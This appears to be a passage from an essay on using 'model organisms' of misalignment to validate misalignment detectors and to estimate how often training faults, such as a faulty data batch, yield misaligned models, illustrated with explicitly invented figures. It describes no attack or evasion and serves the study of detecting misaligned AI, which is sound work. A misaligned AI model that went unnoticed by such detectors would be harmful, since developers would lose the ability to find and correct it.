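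A test of a detection method is closest to a drug screen, because what ultimately matters is whether success on organisms predicts success on deployed models. Drug researchers can check their screens against drugs that work in patients, but there are very few confirmed cases of natural misalignment on which to check a detector. For now, researchers therefore have to rely on other similarities between organisms and naturally misaligned models, and which similarities matter depends on what the detector measures. They can ignore how an organism became misaligned only if the training left no traces that the detector could pick up. Because such traces vary with the training method, a detector needs testing on organisms made in several ways. It also needs testing on aligned models, because a detector that flagged every model would pass a test that used only misaligned ones.

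Estimates of likelihood are the most demanding. For one possible cause, such as a faulty batch of training data, the calculation is

chance of misalignment from this cause = chance that training includes the cause × chance that the cause produces misalignment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of training runs include a faulty batch and that 30% of organisms trained on a similar batch become misaligned. The estimate is then that 3% of runs produce a misaligned model. If the company's base model is only a fifth as susceptible as the one in the experiment, the true figure is 0.6%. The estimate also depends on the dose, what the model learned earlier, and whether the company and the researchers count the same behaviour as misaligned. If the company gives the model safety training afterwards, remission validity also matters.

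Researchers may not need to know the mechanism if they have tested models and doses like those in real training. Knowing it matters much more when they extrapolate to a larger model or a new training method, because the relation they measured may not hold there. Even an organism that met every criterion would supply only the second factor in the calculation. The first has to come from developers' records of how often their training data and tasks contain such faults.
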